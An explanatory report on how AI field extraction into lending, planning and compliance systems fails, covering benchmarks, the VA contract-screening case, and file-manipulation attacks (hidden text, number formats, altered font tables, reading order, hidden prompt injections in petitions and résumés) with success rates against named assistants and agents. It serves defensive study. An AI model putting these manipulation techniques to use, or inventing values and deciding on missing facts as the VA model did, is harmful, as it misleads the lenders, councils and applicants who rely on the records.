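# Security failures when AI extracts document fields into databases and compliance systems

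## How a document becomes a database record and a decision

Field extraction means copying specified facts from a document into named fields in a database, such as "monthly income" or "date of birth". Clerks in banks, insurance companies, hospitals, personnel departments and public offices have long done this work. Many of these organisations now use AI models to read applications, payslips, medical records and contracts and return the facts in a format that other programs can use. Those programs then apply rules to the facts, such as a lender's limit on how much debt a borrower may carry.

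The security problem is that the program applying the rule usually works from a handful of stored values and never opens the document, so a wrong value produces a wrong decision with no visible fault. Some wrong values come from ordinary misreading, and others come from people who would profit from a particular number and also supply the document meant to prove it.

### An invented loan application

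Suppose a loan applicant has monthly debt payments of 1,500 and uploads a payslip showing a monthly income of 3,400. The lender refuses anyone whose debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) is above 40%. This applicant's ratio is 1,500 / 3,400, or 44.1%, so the lender should refuse the loan. If the software swaps two digits and stores the income as 4,300, the ratio becomes 34.9% and the lender approves the loan.

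A smaller error can also reverse the refusal. Any stored income of 3,750 or more brings the ratio down to 40% or below, so overstating the income by 350 is enough. If the income is misread as 3,600, the ratio is 41.7% and the refusal stands. The effect of a wrong value therefore depends on the lender's threshold as well as the size of the error.

### From upload to decision

The applicant chooses the file and so everything in it, including text layers and other content that an ordinary viewer does not display. At this point the lender controls only which file types and sizes it accepts and which account the upload comes through. If the payslip was originally on paper, the scan has already lost the watermark and the feel of the sheet.

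Next, software called a parser turns the file into text or tables before a model reads it. If the file holds only an image of a page, the parser uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the image of the text into characters. The lender or its vendor picks the parser, but the applicant controls what goes into it. Parsing typically discards fonts, colours, stamps and much of the layout, so a figure printed under "net pay" may come out as one number in a row of numbers. It can also produce an extraction divergence, a difference between what a person sees in the file and what the parser passes to the model. Some systems skip parsing and give the model an image of the page. They keep the layout but may lose small print when they shrink the image.

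The model then receives the text or image, the operator's instructions and a schema, which lists the fields the model must return and the type and permitted values of each. For the loan, these fields might be an employer's name, a pay date and a positive number for monthly income. For English planning data, Digital Land's *Article 4 direction* specifies that a record may omit its start date, but any start date included must be a datetime value. Many systems also use structured output, which forces the model's output into the form the schema prescribes but doesn't ensure that the values are correct.

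The operator writes the instructions and the schema, the applicant supplies the document, and the model receives both as one body of material. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model follows text in the document as if it were an instruction from the operator. Extraction also discards anything the schema has no field for, such as a footnote explaining that this month's pay includes a one-off bonus. It tends to discard uncertainty too, since a clearly printed 3,400 and a barely legible one look identical in the database. A careful system at least keeps each value's source location, meaning its page and position in the document.

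Validation means automatic checks on an extracted value before the system stores or uses it. The lender writes these checks, but the values they check come from the applicant. A check might reject text in a number field or an out-of-date payslip, but an income of 3,400 extracted as 4,300 would pass because both figures are plausible. The system usually records only the result, not how close the value came to failing.

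The software writes the value to the database under its own credentials, which normally allow far more than the applicant could do. This difference in permissions between the person submitting a document and the software processing it is the privilege gap. An applicant who cannot edit the lender's records can submit a document that causes the software to edit them. The write may also replace an older value and drop the link to the source page. After that, an income of 4,300 misread from a payslip looks the same as one that an employer confirmed by telephone.

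The lender sets the decision rule, which uses only two numbers from the file, debt payments and income. A lender that stores only "approved" doesn't keep even the ratio of debt payments to income.

A person may review the case before or after the decision, but they can catch a swapped digit only if the lender's review screen shows the payslip beside the extracted field. Some cases go from document to decision with no person involved, which is called straight-through processing. The American lending platform Upstart says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its side. That figure covers loans as a whole rather than the reading of documents, but it gives an idea of how rarely a person may check an input before it affects a decision.

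The system should log every one of these stages. The stored logs form the audit trail, which an investigator can use to reconstruct where a value came from, how it changed and how it was used. The operator decides what to keep and for how long, and storage costs and privacy law are both reasons to delete records.

### Three questions about every value

In the loan case, the stored value can differ from the document, the document can be false, or the write or decision can go ahead without permission from someone authorized to give it. Each of these failures can happen without the other two.

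| Case | Actual income | Income on payslip | Stored income | Ratio | Outcome | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct handling | 3,400 | 3,400 | 3,400 | 44.1% | Refused | Nothing |
| Misreading | 3,400 | 3,400 | 4,300 | 34.9% | Approved | Match with the document |
| Forged payslip | 3,400 | 4,300 | 4,300 | 34.9% | Approved | Truth of the document |
| Approval without authority | 3,400 | 3,400 | 3,400 | 44.1% | Approved | Authorisation |

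In the misreading case, the applicant is honest and the software was authorized to write to the income field, but it wrote the wrong number. With the forged payslip, the software extracts the data without error, so a test of extraction accuracy would count it as a success. Forgery aimed at software is a form of data injection, in which someone plants false facts in a document for software to extract but includes no instruction to the model. In the last case, all the data are correct and the ratio is above the limit, but an employee or program without authority to override the rule has set the status to "approved".

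A correct decision can hide a failure. If the applicant had really earned 4,300, a trainee who approved the loan would have made the right decision without the authority to make it. If a forged payslip shows 4,300 and the software misreads it as 3,400, the lender correctly refuses the loan, even though the document is false and the stored value does not match it.

Each question also needs its own evidence. Comparing the field with the page shows whether they match. Checking whether the page is true requires an outside source, such as the employer or the tax authority. Checking whether a write or decision was authorised requires knowing which permissions were in force when it took place.

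### Four kinds of system

The oldest approach uses a fixed template. An operator marks positions on a known form, and the software copies whatever characters OCR finds in the box for income. It cannot follow an instruction written on the page because it cannot interpret one. But if an employer redesigns its payslip, the software may copy the tax deducted as income.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce text. It can find the income in the parser's output from a payslip even if nobody has described the payslip's layout to it. It receives only that output, so it cannot check whether the parser dropped, garbled or added anything.

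Other models read page images directly. They can use layout, stamps and handwriting, and their input is closer to what a human reader sees. They can still misread a digit or follow an instruction printed on the page.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools, which may let it search a database and change its records. In an extraction-only system, ordinary program code decides which record receives the income and what happens next. If an agent with database tools makes those choices, a manipulated document can affect the action as well as the extracted value. Vendors are moving toward such agents. MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) describes a platform, in preview for American agencies since October 2026, that combines multistep agents with connections to existing agency systems. The documents it may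 process include pay stubs, leases and W-2 forms (the annual wage statements of American employers). Google says these connections inherit the existing access controls. How much this protects records depends on whether a connection can change them or only read them.

### A mortgage income check

Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from American lenders, has a real process similar to the one in the invented loan example. *AIM for Income Using Employment Data with Digitized Paystubs and W-2s* (2024) describes the steps. The lender collects the borrower's payslips and W-2 forms, digitises them with its own OCR or a vendor's, and sends the data to a Freddie Mac interface, which returns a preliminary income calculation. The lender can then submit the loan to Loan Product Advisor, Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system, with an identification number that points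 to the same data. Vendors can handle the middle steps. For example, Ocrolus' *Freddie Mac AIM Check integration* turns the extracted data into a request in a standard format, submits it and displays the result on the lender's screen.

The calculation therefore uses values that another party's software extracted from the payslips, while the payslips stay in the lender's mortgage file. One check prevents the calculation if the payslip is dated more than 30 days before the lender received the application. The lender must also confirm that the data belong to the right borrower and employer, and verify the borrower's employment again shortly before closing.

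A lender that sells a loan to Freddie Mac makes representations and warranties, which are contractual promises about the loan's quality. For eligible income taken from payslips, Freddie Mac releases the lender from its promise that the calculation is accurate, but the lender remains responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the payslip data. The lender therefore bears the risk that the borrower forged the payslip or that the OCR misread it.

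Under Freddie Mac's *AIM for Income Using Employment Data* (2024), the relief for reports from a payroll data provider is wider, covering the data as well as the calculation. Freddie Mac's *Selling Updates* (2026) extended similar relief to tax transcript data submitted through a new interface from 28 June 2026. Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor (LPA) Feedback Message Updates* (2026) still limits relief for payslip income to the calculation. Freddie Mac appears more willing to accept the risk of false data when the borrower has not handled the data.

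### Extract and England's planning records

Extract is a British government tool that turns old planning documents into digital records. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) built it with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). Every council in England has had access since 4 June 2026, according to i.AI's *Building better planning*. The tool handles conservation areas, tree preservation orders, and Article 4 directions, which withdraw certain rights to build without a planning application.

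A council officer selects the document type and uploads a scan. As MHCLG's *Extract* (2025) explained at the prototype stage, a language model extracts dates, locations and decisions, and structured output makes the answers fit the ministry's published schemas. To process a map, the software finds it within the document, aligns it with a modern map using place names and the shapes of roads and buildings, traces the marked trees or boundaries, and converts them to coordinates.

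Extract produces a draft record. The officer reviews each element, with the original document available in a pop-up window, then downloads the finished record for the council's own system or the national Planning Data Platform. i.AI's *Extract evaluation*, which compared the tool's output with existing records for 413 documents, predicted that about two-thirds of drafts would need only minor edits and judged Extract "not suitable to be an automated solution". It also found that some of Extract's records matched their documents but were out of date, because they included trees that had been felled since the order was made and that the council had therefore left out of its own version.

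Extract's documents are mostly official records from the council's own files, so a hostile author is less likely than in the loan case, where documents arrive in the lender's inbox. That may change as the tool grows. The ministry's planning team announced a closed pilot for Section 106 agreements in a reply to a reader of MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026). Developers negotiate these agreements with councils and have a financial interest in them.

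It is harder to judge how directly the tool affects decisions. The *Privacy policy for Extract* rules out automated decisions with significant effects on individuals and leaves planning decisions to council staff. An early description, Digital Land's *A note on the technology*, went further and treated the tool as exempt from the government's algorithmic transparency record, on the ground that it does not assist any decision with public effect. But MHCLG's *Extract* (2026) presents the data as something decision-makers can rely on once officers have verified them.

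A separate tool, PlanAssist, is already used at that later stage. It compares homeowners' applications with restrictions such as tree preservation orders and drafts a report for the officer who decides. OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %* reports PlanAssist's expansion from three councils to fifteen and says that, according to Google DeepMind, officers in the trials approved more than 70% of its reports unchanged. If the record such a tool uses leaves out a protected tree, the draft report will omit it too, and the officer may have no reason to check the original order.

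## Reading errors that occur without an attacker

Extraction software makes mistakes even on genuine documents that nobody has tampered with.

### Five kinds of error

The software can misread a value, omit it, invent one, or put a real value in the wrong field. It can also stop before the end of the document, an error called truncation, and lose the remaining values. The table applies each error to the fictional loan applicant, whose income of 3,400 and debts of 1,500 give a debt-to-income ratio of 44.1%, above the limit of 40%.

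| Error | What the software does | Stored income | Stored debts | Ratio | Visible gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread value | Swaps two digits of the income | 4,300 | 1,500 | 34.9% | No |
| Omitted value | Leaves out a car payment of 300 | 3,400 | 1,200 | 35.3% | Only if the schema has a field for car payments |
| Invented value | Puts 400 in an "other income" field that the page leaves blank | 3,800 | 1,500 | 39.5% | No |
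| Wrong field | Stores three months' pay to date as monthly income | 10,200 | 1,500 | 14.7% | No |
| Truncation | Misses a second page listing debts of 400 | 3,400 | 1,100 | 32.4% | Only if someone knows how many pages or debts to expect |

Any of these errors would get the applicant approved. Only omission and truncation can leave a gap that somebody might notice, and even an empty field is ambiguous, because it may have been blank on the page.

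*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) shows several systems' outputs beside the correct values. Given a poor scan of a list of parties to a bankruptcy, a small open model called Lift 9B changed "Pike" to "Pkwy" in a street address and the surname "Gruneir" to "Gruner". Both results look like normal entries. Codex GPT-5.5, a coding agent from OpenAI, removed the spaces from the same addresses, which a reader would notice at once.

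AI tools made other errors on a payment statement from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Claude Code Opus 4.8, Anthropic's coding agent, left the fields for the claims' allowed amounts empty. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, recorded an approved claim as denied. The statement gives no status for individual services, but a Datalab product filled one in by copying the status of the whole claim. An invented value can therefore consist of real text from elsewhere on the page.

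The clearest case of values in the wrong fields comes from a Texas form about the disposal of water from oil wells. The form gives 17 for the oil skimmed from the water and 25 for the tolerance, the amount the operator need not return, so nothing is due back to the oil leases. Gemma4 26B, an open Google model, skipped one figure and moved the following ones down a line. Its output gives 60,922 for the skimmed oil (actually the total volume of water), 17 for the tolerance and 25 for the amount due. One field is empty, but the four wrong numbers after it look normal.

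### Two benchmarks named ExtractBench

Two groups published unrelated tests of extraction software in 2026 and gave them the same name. Both groups work for companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, February 2026) tested six general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 35 PDFs totalling 2,076 pages. The documents were company financial reports, credit agreements, research papers, CVs and sports results. Human annotators spent about 68 hours preparing 12,867 correct values to compare with the models' answers. Each model had to follow a schema and return its answers as JSON, a text format that programs can read.

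The schema for the financial reports had 369 fields, and none of the 42 attempts at it produced valid output. Most of these failures are weak evidence of how well the models read. In 19 attempts the model returned nothing usable, and in 20 it put a stray comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON parsers reject. These failures are less dangerous than a valid answer containing a wrong value, because they stop the process before anything reaches the database and the operator finds out about them.

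Across the documents, 107 of 210 attempts gave valid output. Forcing the output into the schema lowered that number to 77, partly because the providers' software rejected some schemas. Among the 107 valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed the comparison with the correct values. The rate might well be lower on the documents the models failed to complete, which were generally harder. On the other hand, a whole list can count as one field, so a few mistakes among the athletes in a sports result can make the entire list fail.

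The number of values to extract affected results more than the number of pages. Credit agreements averaged 137 pages but had only 13 fields, and the four Google and OpenAI models got 81% to 87% of the fields right. The two Anthropic models scored zero because Anthropic's interface limited PDFs to 100 pages. Research papers were much shorter and had 16 fields, but some fields were lists of more than 100 citations. Only 39% of attempts on these papers produced valid output.

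Ferguson and colleagues work for Contextual AI, which sells AI software to businesses. The company may benefit if buyers conclude that general-purpose models are not enough, although its researchers did not enter a product of their own.

Zhang and colleagues published the July benchmark. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service called LlamaExtract. They tested 14 systems, including three versions of LlamaExtract, on 370 documents totaling 4,869 pages. The documents came from eight business areas, among them finance, health care and government, and included scanned and handwritten forms.

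The main score combines precision, the share of returned values that are correct, with recall, the share of expected values that the system returned correctly. The most expensive version of LlamaExtract came first with 95.6%, followed by Codex GPT-5.5 with 93.6%. LlamaIndex chose the documents, the schemas and its competitors' settings, and it ran Codex at low reasoning effort, so the results are weak evidence that LlamaExtract is the better of the two. The company has released its data and scoring code, so others can repeat the test.

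The February failure was on 369 fields, but in the July results Codex, the open model Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and all three versions of LlamaExtract returned output for American income tax returns with schemas of more than 1,300 fields. Other systems still failed on large schemas. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, returned nothing for any document whose schema had more than 150 fields.

Long documents caused a less visible failure. On documents of more than 50 pages, most of the values Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were correct (83.7% precision), but it left out nearly three-quarters of the expected values (26.5% recall). On tables with more than a thousand rows, every model that answered in a single pass scored below 10%. The output can be a tidy list that ends early. If a bank's extracted copy of a sanctions list were cut off this way, checks against it would clear everyone whose name was missing.

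Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a system could show where on the page a correct value came from. Each system had to draw a box around the value. The box counted only if the value was correct and the box's overlap with the correct box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

The best version of LlamaExtract scored 84.9% for finding the right page but 46.4% for finding the right words. The word test is strict, because a box more than twice the size of the correct one fails even if it contains the value. General-purpose models and coding agents scored zero on both tests because they do not return source locations by default. An operator who uses one of them without adding a tool that locates sources has to search the document to check a value that looks normal.

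### Valid form and correct content

Models also make mistakes on much simpler documents. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested 22 open models on 995 short emails about matters such as sick leave and equipment loans. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write the emails from known data, then checked the results by hand. They also tested GPT-4o for comparison. Most of the models are now out of date, so the scores are more useful for showing the kinds of error than for judging current accuracy.

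GPT-4o scored 0.96 on individual fields but only 0.52 on fully correct records, although each record held only about five to nine values. The 0.96 also overstates the share of values that were exactly right. The emails contained about 6,400 values, so if 4% had been wrong, at most about 255 emails could have contained an error, but 473 did. This is mainly because the field score gives partial credit for near misses, such as a name with one wrong letter. A near miss may be useless to a program that searches for an exact name.

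With the schema enforced, GPT-4o produced 555 faulty records instead of 473, and 98% of them contained a wrong value. With DeepSeek's R1 models, enforcement eliminated missing fields, but almost every faulty record then contained a wrong value. Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that enforcement shifts the work from repairing the output's form to checking its content. An operator may therefore get fewer visible gaps but more wrong values that look plausible.

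### From single fields to whole records

If each field has a 99% chance of being correct and errors in different fields are independent, a 40-field record has a 66.9% chance (0.99^40) of being fully correct. About one record in three would therefore contain at least one error. With 369 fields, only 2.5% of records would be fully correct. For 99% of 40-field records to be fully correct, the accuracy per field would have to be about 99.975%.

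Real errors often occur together. On the Texas form, one skipped figure made the next four wrong. Suppose the 40 fields form ten groups of four, and each group is either all correct or all wrong. With the same 99% accuracy per field, the share of fully correct records rises to 0.99^10, or 90.4%. If all 40 fields are correct or wrong together, 99% of records are fully correct and 1% are entirely wrong.

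The average is the same each time, 40 wrong values per 100 records. When errors within a record are correlated, fewer records are faulty, but those that are contain more wrong values on average. They may also be easier to spot, because a record with many wrong values is more likely to contain one that looks absurd.

The same error can also recur across many records. If the software always takes the year-to-date figure from one employer's payslips, the error may affect only 1% of a lender's applicants but all of those who work for that employer. A random sample of 100 applications would contain no such case about 37% of the time, but someone who discovers the pattern can reliably predict the error.

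Correlated errors also limit what a lender gains by running a second model and comparing the answers. If two models each get 1% of fields wrong independently, both will be wrong on 0.01% of fields. If they always fail on the same fields, both will be wrong on 1%, and the comparison won't catch an error when both return the same wrong value.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they prepared the answer key for their benchmark. They compared systems from different model families because systems from the same family share mistakes. But for many of the documents, a value could enter the answer key without a person checking it if every system agreed on it, so a mistake they all made could count as correct.

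### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In 2025 an extraction program at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) assigned the same wrong value to a large number of contracts. President Trump had ordered agencies in February to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote the program to find contracts the VA could cancel, and ProPublica (2025) later obtained it. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government. He finished a first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

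The program gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In a second step, it judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model the VA already had under contract.

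The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica describes these values as hallucinated. It also reports that the model sometimes copied an irrelevant number from the page, which would put a real value in the wrong field. In other cases, the program gave the model an outdated version of the contract, so even a correctly copied value could be wrong.

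Public databases such as USASpending already held accurate contract values, so extracting them was unnecessary. Seeing the same $34 million value on 1,100 contracts should also have been a warning, even though that value is plausible for a single contract.

The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable." Wrong values were one problem. Another was that the model had to judge what counted as "direct patient care" from instructions that didn't explain how the VA works, so it flagged several contracts for office internet service.

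In another case, the model marked every field "not found" but still flagged the contract, on the assumption that it was for administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The program made a decision even though the data showed that the facts were missing.

Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes and told ProPublica he would never recommend running his code and acting on its output. He said VA staff later corrected the wrong values and no cancellation went ahead without human review. The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling or reducing them.

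ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. It did not tie any of these cancellations to a wrong contract value, but its reporting gives some reason to doubt how thorough the review was. VA employees said that in earlier rounds, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had little time to defend a contract; one said a few hours. An internal email from that period limited the justification to 255 characters.

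### How an applicant can exploit accidental errors

After Lavingia published his code, VA contractors wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts. People who depend on a decision have good reason to learn how the software reads their documents. A loan applicant can go further than the contractors did, because the applicant makes the scan and may be able to submit it more than once.

Suppose the lender's software has a 1% chance of reading the payslip's 3,400 as 3,750 or more, which is enough for approval. If each new scan has the same independent chance, an applicant who submits 20 scans has an 18% chance of at least one favourable error. If blurred or crooked scans raise the chance to 5% each, the chance over 20 scans is 64%. The payslip itself is genuine every time. A bad scan is also easy to explain as carelessness, unlike a file built to show software something that people cannot see.

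The method works only if the applicant learns the result of each attempt, for example because the website shows the extracted income or gives an instant decision. The lender must also allow repeated uploads and not compare them. Some systems return the same answer each time they receive the same file, so the applicant might need to make a new scan. A lender could also ask for a clearer copy whenever the software reports low confidence in a value.

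None of the three benchmarks tests repeated submission, but Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on poor scans. They made degraded copies of 38 documents by rotating the pages slightly and adding defects such as fax noise, photocopier shading or dust. Codex GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% on these copies, compared with 93.4% on ordinary scanned pages. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88.6% on the copies, higher than its overall score of 79.8%.

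These scores come from different sets of documents, so they do not isolate the effect of scan quality. They suggest that an applicant would have to know or test how a particular system handles a poor scan. The scores also include errors in every direction, but the applicant needs one that raises the income or lowers the debts.

Accidental errors can favour loan applicants even if nobody tries to exploit them. Suppose a lender's software misreads ten incomes in every thousand, five too high and five too low. The five applicants with understated incomes have a reason to complain, and the lender corrects their records. The other five have no such reason and may not know about the mistake. The remaining errors all make approval more likely.

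## Files that show people one thing and software another

The errors described so far occur on pages that a person could read correctly. Someone can also build a file that gives a person and the software different text, creating an extraction divergence. For example, a loan applicant could submit a file that shows the loan officer their true income but gives the software a higher figure.

A viewer, such as Adobe Acrobat or Excel, draws the page for a person to read. A parser collects the text, usually without drawing anything, so its output can differ from what the person sees. A PDF stores the instructions for drawing characters separately from the information about which letters and digits they represent. As Liu and Ming point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), the PDF standard does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to agree. A Word, Excel or PowerPoint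 file is a ZIP archive that keeps text, formatting and layout in different parts.

### Five mechanisms

The simplest method is to add text that people cannot see, by colouring it white on a white page, making it too small to notice, placing it beyond the edge of the page or covering it with a picture. Many parsers return this text along with the visible text. Office files can also hide text in places such as hidden Excel rows and picture descriptions.

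A parser can also skip text that people do see. Word stores headers, footers and footnotes apart from the main text, and some parsers read only the main text.

The number stored in a spreadsheet cell can differ from the number on the screen, because the cell also has a number format that controls how Excel displays the value. Many parsers return the stored value and ignore the format.

Reading order can change too. A PowerPoint slide stores the positions of its text boxes but not the order in which to read them, so each parser applies its own rule. PDFs have a similar problem with columns, because the order of the text in the file may differ from its order on the page.

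The last mechanism uses fonts. A PDF stores each character as a numeric code. The font supplies the shape for that code, and a separate table can supply the character for a parser to return. If someone edits the table to swap 3 and 4, a parser will read 4,300 from a payslip that shows 3,400. The edit affects every 3 and 4 in that font, so a careful forger would use the altered font only for the income. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in material such as web pages by altering the shapes rather than the table.

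The table applies each mechanism to the fictional applicant with an income of 3,400 and debts of 1,500. The lender's limit is again 40%.

| Mechanism | What the loan officer sees | What the parser returns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Income of 3,400 | Income of 13,400, because of an invisible 1 | 11.2% |
| Skipped text | Debts of 1,500, including a car payment of 300 in a text box | Debts of 1,200 | 35.3% |
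| Number format | Debts of 1500 | Debts of 150, because the format adds the last zero | 4.4% |
| Reading order | 3,400 for this month and 4,300 for last month | The same two amounts with their labels exchanged | 34.9% |
| Altered font | Income of 3,400 | Income of 4,300 | 34.9% |

Only the first of these five cases needs hidden text. In all of them, the loan officer sees an accurate document that supports refusing the loan, while the software receives figures that support approving it.

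### A budget of $1,000 or $1,000,000

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet whose total is stored as 1,000,000. The cell's number format ends in a comma, which makes Excel display the number divided by a thousand. Anyone who opens the file sees $1,000. Li gave a cell like this to seven parsers. Six returned 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika returned $1,000.

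Accountants use this format legitimately to show figures in thousands. If a heading gives the unit, the displayed 1,000 and the stored 1,000,000 mean the same amount. Even then, if the parser gives a model the heading "in thousands" with the stored 1,000,000, the model may record a billion. Without a heading, the software processes a million-dollar budget that the reader approved as a thousand dollars.

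Comparing the extracted value with the cell would not reveal the problem, since the cell does contain 1,000,000. Adding up the line items may not help either. In one of Li's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 found that the total matched the line items, because the parser had ignored the format of both.

A lender's range check would probably reject an income that was a thousand times too high, but smaller changes are possible. Li also tested a format that adds fixed characters after a number, which could make the debts of 150 in the table appear as 1500.

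### What parsers do with Office files

To find out which text reaches a model, Li placed unique marker words in the places where an Office file can hold text, which Li calls channels. Li then searched the output of ten widely used open-source parsers for the markers. In 19 channels, at least one parser returned text that the ordinary view hides. In 12 others, at least one parser dropped text that the ordinary view shows.

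PowerPoint parsers mostly erred by returning text that an audience would not see. Microsoft's markitdown returned such text from nine channels, including hidden slides and speaker notes. The main problem with Word parsers was missing text, and two of them dropped six kinds of visible text.

An operator who rejected every file with these features would also reject legitimate ones. Li checked 2,229 real files from public collections. Hidden text appeared in 7% of the Word documents and footers in 56%. In 7% of the spreadsheets, a number format made a displayed value materially different from the stored one.

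### Five attacks on assistants and agents

Li then built five kinds of misleading file. The first hid a false claim of security certification in a report. The second put a pump's pressure limit in a footer, where some parsers would miss it. The third used the number format from the budget example.

The fourth file was a slide that read "Contractor indemnifies Client", with each word in its own text box. Li listed the boxes from right to left in the file and placed each one invisibly higher than the one to its left. A parser that read the boxes in file order, or sorted them by exact height, would return "Client indemnifies Contractor". The fifth file hid the letters "un" in front of the visible word "authorized".

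Li tried the files on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which can open files and run code. An attack counted as a success if the system gave the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials.

| System | Hidden claim | Skipped footer | Number format | Text order | Hidden prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
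| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each system failed all ten trials of at least one attack. The results depended heavily on how the file reached the model. Google's Gemini failed every time, while Antigravity, a Google coding agent, failed in 22% of trials. Antigravity and Claude Code often unpacked the Office file and inspected its parts, while Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI relied on ordinary text extraction.

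None of these tests used a production extraction system. The chat assistants were asked to summarise a file, and Li used only a few documents for each attack. A lender's system might use a different parser, read page images or reject an implausible value.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to field extraction, Li gave three current models the text that markitdown had produced and asked each a simple question, such as the total due on an invoice. The experiment covered every attack except the one on text order. All three models gave the false answer every time, but answered correctly when Li supplied text from a clean version of the document. A lender that used markitdown would start from the same wrong text and would have to rely on its other checks for protection.

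### The same problem in PDFs

Liu and Ming found 25 ways to make the text extracted from a PDF differ from what the page displays. They tested these on 16 PDF programs, and each method worked on at least one program. Ten of the programs could both display a page and extract its text. Adobe Acrobat was the most consistent of these, but its extracted text still differed from its displayed page for nine of the methods.

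Liu and Ming also tested seven commercial AI services, which gave false answers for 12 to 21 of the 25 methods. Three Anthropic models of different capability failed on the same 15 methods, which suggests that the shared software for reading files mattered more than the model. When the researchers removed the manipulation from the files, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

Kimi, a Chinese AI service, largely ignored separate paragraphs of hidden text. But when the page showed the review code LARK-27 and the file contained the hidden characters XQ9 directly after it, Kimi usually returned the longer code. An income field also holds a short value, and one hidden digit beside it is enough to change a decision. A filter that looks for suspicious paragraphs may miss that digit.

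### False facts and instructions

None of Li's files contained instructions for the model, so they are examples of data injection rather than prompt injection. According to an article on Mondaq, a Brazilian court fined two lawyers who had put white text in a petition to tell the court's AI not to challenge it. That was an attempted prompt injection, whereas putting white text in a CV to claim a degree the applicant does not have would be data injection.

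The Mondaq article also cites, without naming it, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 196,682 résumés in two collections and flagged 2,030 (1.0%) for hidden injections. Their data came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that employs one of them and uses their detectors in its products.

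Of the flagged résumés, 90.5% in one collection and 95.7% in the other contained hidden professional content and no instruction. The researchers call all of this data injection, but some of it may be true. Some applicants hid lists of skills, and the manual check covered whether the text was invisible and meant to manipulate screening, not whether the applicant had the skills. The Mondaq article describes the hidden text as fabricated skills, fictitious work history and phantom credentials, which the study's method cannot establish.

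The 1% figure could be too high or too low. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues estimated that 86.1% of the detector's flags were correct. At that rate, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained real injections, or 0.9% of the total. They call their estimate a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases. They checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found no injections. But with a sample of 100, up to about 3% of the cleared résumés could still contain them. That would be about 1,800 résumés, more than twice the number of real injections they estimate the detectors found in the same set.

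The trend is also less clear than some accounts suggest. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes it as accelerating quickly, but in the collection that goes back furthest, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other collection, the number of such résumés kept growing because total applications grew. In 2019, before screening with language models became common, applicants were already hiding skills, probably to influence keyword searches.

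Hidden false facts may work better than hidden instructions against extraction systems. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites the hireEZ study as finding that false qualifications can be more reliable because many systems sort a résumé into fields before scoring it. In the hireEZ study, this is only a hypothesis about why applicants prefer hidden facts. It is plausible, because a program that extracts skills has a field for a false skill but not for a command.

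Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three general prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged almost every résumé without hidden text. The test favoured the researchers' own detectors, which had selected the 100 cases. Still, the poor results make sense, because a false line about work experience looks like any other line in a résumé once a parser has removed its colour and size.

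### Reading the page as an image

An operator can avoid the parser's text by rendering each page as an image and giving the model only that image. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against the differences they studied. Invisible text and altered character tables then cannot reach the model directly.

Li's tests of Notion, a document application that lets users choose between AI models, support this view. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the extracted text and failed every trial of all five attacks. Grok 4.6 also used a vision model to examine the rendered document and resisted every attack.

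The protection works only if the system treats every page this way. Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 of Liu and Ming's methods in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages. In a 120-page document with the manipulated page at the end, 21 of the 25 succeeded. The service seemed to have switched to text extraction, and it didn't notify the user. An applicant could exploit such a switch by adding harmless pages.

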